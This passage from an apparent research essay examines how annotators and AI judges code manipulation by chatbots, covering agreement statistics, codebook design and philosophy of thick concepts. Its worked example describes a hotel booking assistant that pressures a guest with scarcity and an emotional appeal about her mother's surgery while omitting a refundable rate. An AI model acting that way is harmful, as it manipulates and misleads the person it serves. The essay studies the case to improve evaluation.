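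In early tests, GPT-5 mini tended to find more techniques than two expert annotators had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer. The researchers responded by asking the judge for up to three prominent techniques per reply and counting a label as correct if either expert had used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did best, with an accuracy of 98.1% and a precision of 58.3%. This appears to mean that it gave almost every reply at least one correct label, but that about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's.

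After the experts discussed their disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.847 when all decisions were pooled, but 0.597 when every technique counted equally. Pooling gives more weight to the common techniques, so the gap suggests that the experts agreed much less on the rare ones. A study of a rare but serious technique, such as threats, should therefore report the kappa for that technique.

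With this judge, Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, but in only 63.4% of 372 Reddit comments by people on the same topics. The difference may well be real, since chatbots tend to give long explanations. But "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies, could apply to almost any explanation. The judge's prompt also included three worked examples, but none of a reply without any technique. And the researchers used different settings for the Reddit comments, where the judge's accuracy was only 73.3%.

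Because each reply can get at most three labels, a reply with six techniques counts the same in the totals as a reply with three, and the judge has to decide which ones are prominent. This probably makes subtle techniques look rarer than they are.

AI judges don't all err in the same direction. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to find manipulative film dialogues and rejected 914 of the 1,378 it flagged. The judge at Google DeepMind seems to have missed many cases that laypeople saw. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an evaluator who changes the judge or its prompt between two tests could still mistake the effect of that change for a change in the model under test. Running both judges on the same sample of messages would show how large that effect is.

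### Does separating the codes raise agreement?

Annotators agreed most on codes they could check against the text or an accompanying record. For example, they agreed on whether a chatbot had overpraised a book when they had the catalogue description, and on whether a teenager gave in when the text showed it. They agreed least when they had to predict harm. Agreement on techniques fell in between. It was high when the definitions were narrow and the annotators knew them well, and much lower for labels like "gaslighting" that also imply wrongdoing.

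There is very little evidence on how consistently annotators judge respect for rational agency. None of these studies asked them directly whether a message left the target able to weigh reasons. The hidden-influence test has a rough counterpart in the question about clarity of intention, where kappa was 0.303, but the other tests have no counterpart.

The evidence here doesn't show that separating the codes makes people agree more overall. Contro and colleagues found better agreement on the verdict than on any tactic. Even with separate codes, two annotators can't match on both more often than they match on the harder one. If they give the same legitimacy code to 70 of 100 messages, they can give the same pair of codes to at most 70, however well they agree about techniques.

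Coding technique separately from legitimacy shows where the disagreement is, if the technique codes are neutral. Szczęsny and colleagues can see that coding severity needs more work than coding whether influence is present. Akbulut and colleagues know that their judge has trouble with edge cases, but they can't tell from their labels whether the difficulty is in recognising a warning or in deciding whether it was exaggerated. Giving each tactic its own code doesn't solve this problem when the codes are labels like "guilt-tripping", because each code still combines how the attempt works with whether it is legitimate.

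A direct trial would be more useful if it also varied what annotators know. Half of each group could see only the hotel assistant's message, while the other half also saw how many rooms were free. If only the annotators who saw the room count agreed about legitimacy, the others' disagreement came from missing facts, and evaluators could reduce it by giving annotators better records. If annotators who saw the room count still disagreed, they would probably be applying different standards, and the codebook would need to specify which one to use.

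## What annotators still have to decide

Better records would settle some disagreements between annotators, but not all, because no codebook can specify in advance how to weigh every message. Two careful annotators could disagree about the following conversation even if they had all the hotel's records.

A woman tells a hotel's booking assistant that her mother is having an operation on Saturday morning at the hospital across the road, and asks for the cheapest room for Friday night. The assistant offers a non-refundable room for €110 and says that only two rooms are left. She says she wants to ask her brother first, and the assistant replies that rooms near the hospital often sell out by the evening. When she says she would still rather wait, it writes, "Of course. I'd just hate for you to be far from your mum that morning," and she books the room.

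The records show that two rooms really were left and that the hotel sells out on most Fridays. They also show a refundable rate of €125, which the assistant never mentioned. The operator had told the assistant to "help guests get a room before we sell out".

Both annotators code the two statements about supply as scarcity and the remark about her mother as an emotional appeal. They disagree about legitimacy.

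| Decision | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| What to judge | Each message | The whole conversation |
| What stands in for intent | The operator's instruction, which is to help guests | The pattern of replies, which push for a booking whenever she asks to wait |
| Omission | Fair, because she asked for the cheapest room | Misleading, because hospitals postpone operations and €15 more would have let her cancel |
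| Pressure | Mild, because she could have stopped replying | Too much, because she had twice said she wanted to wait |
| Missing facts about her | Presumes that a room near the hospital suits her | Doesn't presume, because her brother might have had a better plan |
| Legitimacy codes | Passes all three criteria | Fails truthfulness and rational agency; "cannot tell" on interests |

### Why both codings are defensible

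The assistant's messages are accurate and fairly gentle when read one at a time, but together they push towards a booking three times, twice after the woman has asked to wait. A codebook could require codes for both the messages and the conversation, but message codes miss pressure that builds up slowly, and a single code for the conversation gives the same label to an assistant that oversteps once in fifty messages and one that oversteps throughout. The codebook writer also has to decide where a conversation begins, for example if the woman had already chatted with the assistant the day before.

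Annotators then have to decide how much the speaker's intention matters. Jongepier and Klenk discuss the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but insists they never realised they were doing it. The apology sounds strange, perhaps because people expect manipulators to mean it. But Baron also thinks someone can manipulate without being aware of their aim, if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

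It is even less clear what intention means for an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps the ones that sell more. It could easily end up with features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them on purpose. Philosophers have suggested several ways to treat such cases, and each would send an annotator to different evidence:

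- If manipulation doesn't require intent, the annotator can judge the messages alone.
- If it does require intent, the annotator has to find a person who meant the messages to work that way, perhaps by reading the operator's instructions.
- If AI systems manipulate only in a looser sense, the evidence may be the same, but the codebook might call the influence "manipulation-like".
- If manipulation is a lack of concern for how influence works, the annotator should look at how the developer selected the system's replies.
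- If the fault lies with a careless designer, the annotator needs to know what the designer did to prevent manipulative replies.

In the hospital case, annotator A relied on the operator's instruction, which sounds helpful. But if the developer had trained the assistant to raise bookings and never checked how it did so, an annotator looking for carelessness would have grounds to fail it regardless of the instruction.

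Omissions remain hard to code even if the codebook counts only those relevant to something the target asked for or obviously wants. The woman asked for the cheapest room, which supports annotator A. She also obviously wants to be near her mother on the day of the operation, whenever that turns out to be, which supports annotator B.

Pressure has no natural threshold either. Faden, Beauchamp and King give an example that they count as manipulation. A doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though unconvinced, agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. At the upper end of the scale, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver propose that pressure becomes coercion if it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it, but it is much harder to say where acceptable encouragement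 ends.

Noggle has recently proposed that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. An annotator could ask whether the woman still thought, when she booked, that it was wiser to wait, but the transcript doesn't show that. Counting repetitions wouldn't be enough, because someone can keep offering good arguments after the other person has asked them to stop. That is excessive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it isn't manipulation.

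Whether the booking served the woman's interests depends on her brother's plans, her budget and how firm the date of the operation was. Annotator A presumes that she wanted what most informed people in her position would want. That presumption favours the operator whenever the target is unusual in a way the transcript doesn't show. Annotator B's caution avoids this bias but would leave many conversations without a code for interests.

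### The objection that some labels cannot be split

The two annotators could agree about the techniques because a codebook can define scarcity without blaming anyone. It is harder to define "gaslighting", "guilt-tripping" and perhaps "manipulative" that way. These may be thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "selfish" as an example. Calling an act selfish criticises it and also describes the person as putting themselves ahead of others.

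John McDowell's "disentangling argument" gives a reason to think that nobody can separate the two parts of such a concept:

1. Suppose a thick concept consists of a judgement and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases as the concept.
2. Someone could then learn to apply the concept to new cases from the description alone, without understanding why people approve or disapprove of them.
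3. Nobody could do that.
4. So the concept doesn't consist of a judgement and a description of that kind.

McDowell imagines an outsider to a community that has its own idea of some virtue, to argue that nobody could apply the community's word to new cases without understanding the values behind it. Similarly, someone who couldn't even imagine the sexual morality behind "lewd" might memorise which acts people had called lewd, but would probably misjudge new ones. It is also hard to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

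Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, also thought the parts were inseparable. He added that a thick concept may make sense only within a particular way of life, so two societies could have different concepts of courage.

If McDowell is right, no neutral definition of "guilt-tripping" will pick out exactly the messages that ordinary speakers would call guilt-tripping. For example, "tells the target that they did something wrong" also covers deserved criticism, and adding more neutral conditions would never make the match exact. A codebook that kept the label would need annotators who understand what is objectionable about guilt trips. If Williams is also right, annotators from different cultures might apply the label to different messages without any of them being mistaken.

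Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider would fail, but not that the parts are inseparable. They argue that the descriptive part of a thick word may give only a general type of case, while values determine which cases of that type count. For example, "distributively just" means roughly that a distribution is good because of certain unspecified features of how it shares things out. An outsider would know that the term applies only to distributions, but not which ones.

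Splitting gaslighting into a technique code, "questions the target's memory", and a legitimacy code works in much the same way. The technique code doesn't have to match the ordinary meaning of "gaslighting", as long as it covers the cases that matter.

Simon Blackburn thinks people need to separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation in order to criticise the concept. Some men call adult women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance. Blackburn argues that objecting to this requires distinguishing the appearance from the admiration. People who think the two are inseparable can reply that they can still deny that anything about such an appearance deserves admiration. For a codebook, Blackburn's point favours recording a technique without adopting the approval or disapproval that usually comes with its name. If a sales team calls its repeated messages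 "dedication" and a customer calls them "nagging", an annotator can code the messages as persistence.

Pekka Väyrynen argues that speakers normally take a thick word's evaluation for granted, and that it isn't part of the word's meaning. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If "chaste" simply stated approval, the denial and the question wouldn't commit them to that approval. Speakers also seem able to set the approval aside by explaining that they mean "chaste" neutrally. However, it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and then add that it wasn't bad in any way, which fits the more common view that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

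If Väyrynen is right, annotators may still hear an accusation in "gaslighting" even when the codebook defines it neutrally. They might then hesitate to apply the label to a helpful correction that meets the definition. A new name such as "questions memory" should make this less likely.

Annotators may not separate description from evaluation in practice, even if the two are separable in principle. The label "high sugar" is almost purely descriptive, yet people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment applied it less readily when a ban depended on it. They concluded that normative judgement doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. As a precaution, a project could have different people assign the technique and legitimacy codes, without telling the technique coders how their labels will be used.

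### Wood's case for a neutral definition

The same question arises for the verdict. Allen Wood argues against defining "manipulation" as something wrong. He gives the example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove them, which the audience might well admire.

Wood also points out that people call things "manipulative" to explain why they are wrong. If someone asks what is wrong with a social media platform, "it's manipulative" seems informative. But if "manipulative" just meant "influencing people wrongly", the answer would be that the platform is wrong because it influences people wrongly. Wood thinks moral arguments should identify facts that give people reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that neutral definitions make this easier.

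The heckler case doesn't settle whether manipulation is bad by definition, because someone who thinks it is can say that something else outweighed the badness in this case. Wood's argument is also aimed at fully moralized definitions, such as "murder is wrongful homicide". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these from definitions that mention a feature people have separate reasons to object to, such as deception.

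A codebook can follow Wood by defining "manipulative" influence as untruthful or failing to respect rational agency, instead of asking annotators whether the influence was wrong. A developer who disputes the verdict can then check the alleged false statement without sharing the annotator's moral views. Intent may also matter less. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wood explains manipulation through its effect on the victim's freedom and rational capacities. An annotator could look for that effect without having to judge a language model's intent.

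A neutral definition may still leave many borderline cases. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition captures manipulation. Cohen sees a continuum from clear manipulation to clearly non-manipulative influence, with no sharp boundary. If that is right, annotators should have a graded scale, and any cut-off for a yes-or-no verdict is partly a policy choice.

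### How far the remedies help

There is good evidence that detailed written guidelines make annotators more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three sets of instructions, 20 to each, and had them all judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
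|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement. People who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their personal opinion, which suggests they relied on their own views. A one-line definition of "respects rational agency" might not raise agreement either.

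Detailed guidelines can include precedents that record how to code a past case and why. Under one precedent, a message urging a guest to book after they have asked to wait might fail on rational agency unless it adds a relevant fact. Both annotators would then pass the message about rooms selling out by the evening and fail the one about the woman's mother. But the codebook writer would soon need another precedent, perhaps for an assistant that sends a new fact every two minutes. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

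Some researchers don't want annotators to apply a single standard. Röttger and colleagues distinguish "prescriptive" annotation, which imposes one standard, from "descriptive" annotation, which records people's differing views. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that record features.) A project that never chooses between prescriptive and descriptive annotation ends up with labels that suit neither aim. A developer testing a model against a policy needs one standard, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. When a researcher wants to know what people think of a message, annotators should give their own views, and their disagreement may be exactly what the study is about.

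Training and practice seem to help less than detailed guidelines. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied the 25 people who labeled influence attempts on teenagers for Szczęsny and colleagues. After training on social influence and the definitions, each person labeled 30 texts. They then attended a question-and-answer session, labeled about 175 more texts, and relabeled the original 30 without seeing their earlier answers. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for their technique labels.

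| Group | Agreement with others, first round | Agreement with others, repeat | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists and communication experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Teenagers, parents and teachers | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

The overall change in agreement between annotators, from 0.319 to 0.327, was not statistically significant. Yet their average certainty about their answers rose significantly, from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take growing confidence as a sign that annotators have started to apply a codebook the same way.

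Using experts helped somewhat, but there were only ten, and their agreement was still low. Their shared training may also lead them to agree without making them better judges of, for example, what a teenager finds humiliating.

Annotators matched their own earlier labels only moderately better than they matched other people's. In the second round, they kept an average of 65% of their labels for each technique. They kept 75% for "show disappointment", which has clear behavioural signs, but 40.8% for "liking". So much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may come from each person labelling inconsistently rather than from differences in outlook.

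Some of the changes may have been improvements. Annotators often replaced broad labels with more specific ones, and in the second round they more often described consequences as possible instead of certain. Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model 30 labeled texts as examples and tested how well it predicted the labels from the main round. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.536 when the examples had the later labels and 0.521 when they had the earlier ones. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators had become more competent, though the difference is small, and the same annotators had produced the labels used for the test.

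Adjudication gives a message a final label even if the question had no clear answer. Szczęsny and colleagues accepted a technique label if at least three of the five annotators chose it. In 84 of the 1,021 texts, no technique had that much support, so a psychologist decided. The researchers published all the original answers and marked the labels that involved an expert, so others can check whether a result depends on those decisions.

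A "cannot tell" option works when annotators lack facts about the woman's interests, but it doesn't fit the dispute over pressure, because both annotators know exactly what the assistant wrote and disagree about how much pressure is acceptable. A codebook could offer "borderline" as a separate answer and require anyone who chooses "cannot tell" to name the fact they would need.

Researchers can also keep each annotator's answer instead of reducing disagreement to one label. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most of a project's annotators aren't Black, a majority vote could build that tendency into the final labels, whereas the separate answers would let researchers detect it.

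The main drawback is the amount of annotation required. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item. One study they mention recruited 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Some annotators would also need to code the same messages twice, so that researchers could tell a lasting difference of opinion from a passing one.

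It seems best to apply one standard to questions with a factual answer, such as whether two rooms were left, and to record the range of annotators' views on how much pressure is acceptable. The developer of the hotel's assistant would still have to choose a cut-off before deciding whether it may send messages like the one about the woman's mother, but could then report how many annotators would have chosen a different one.
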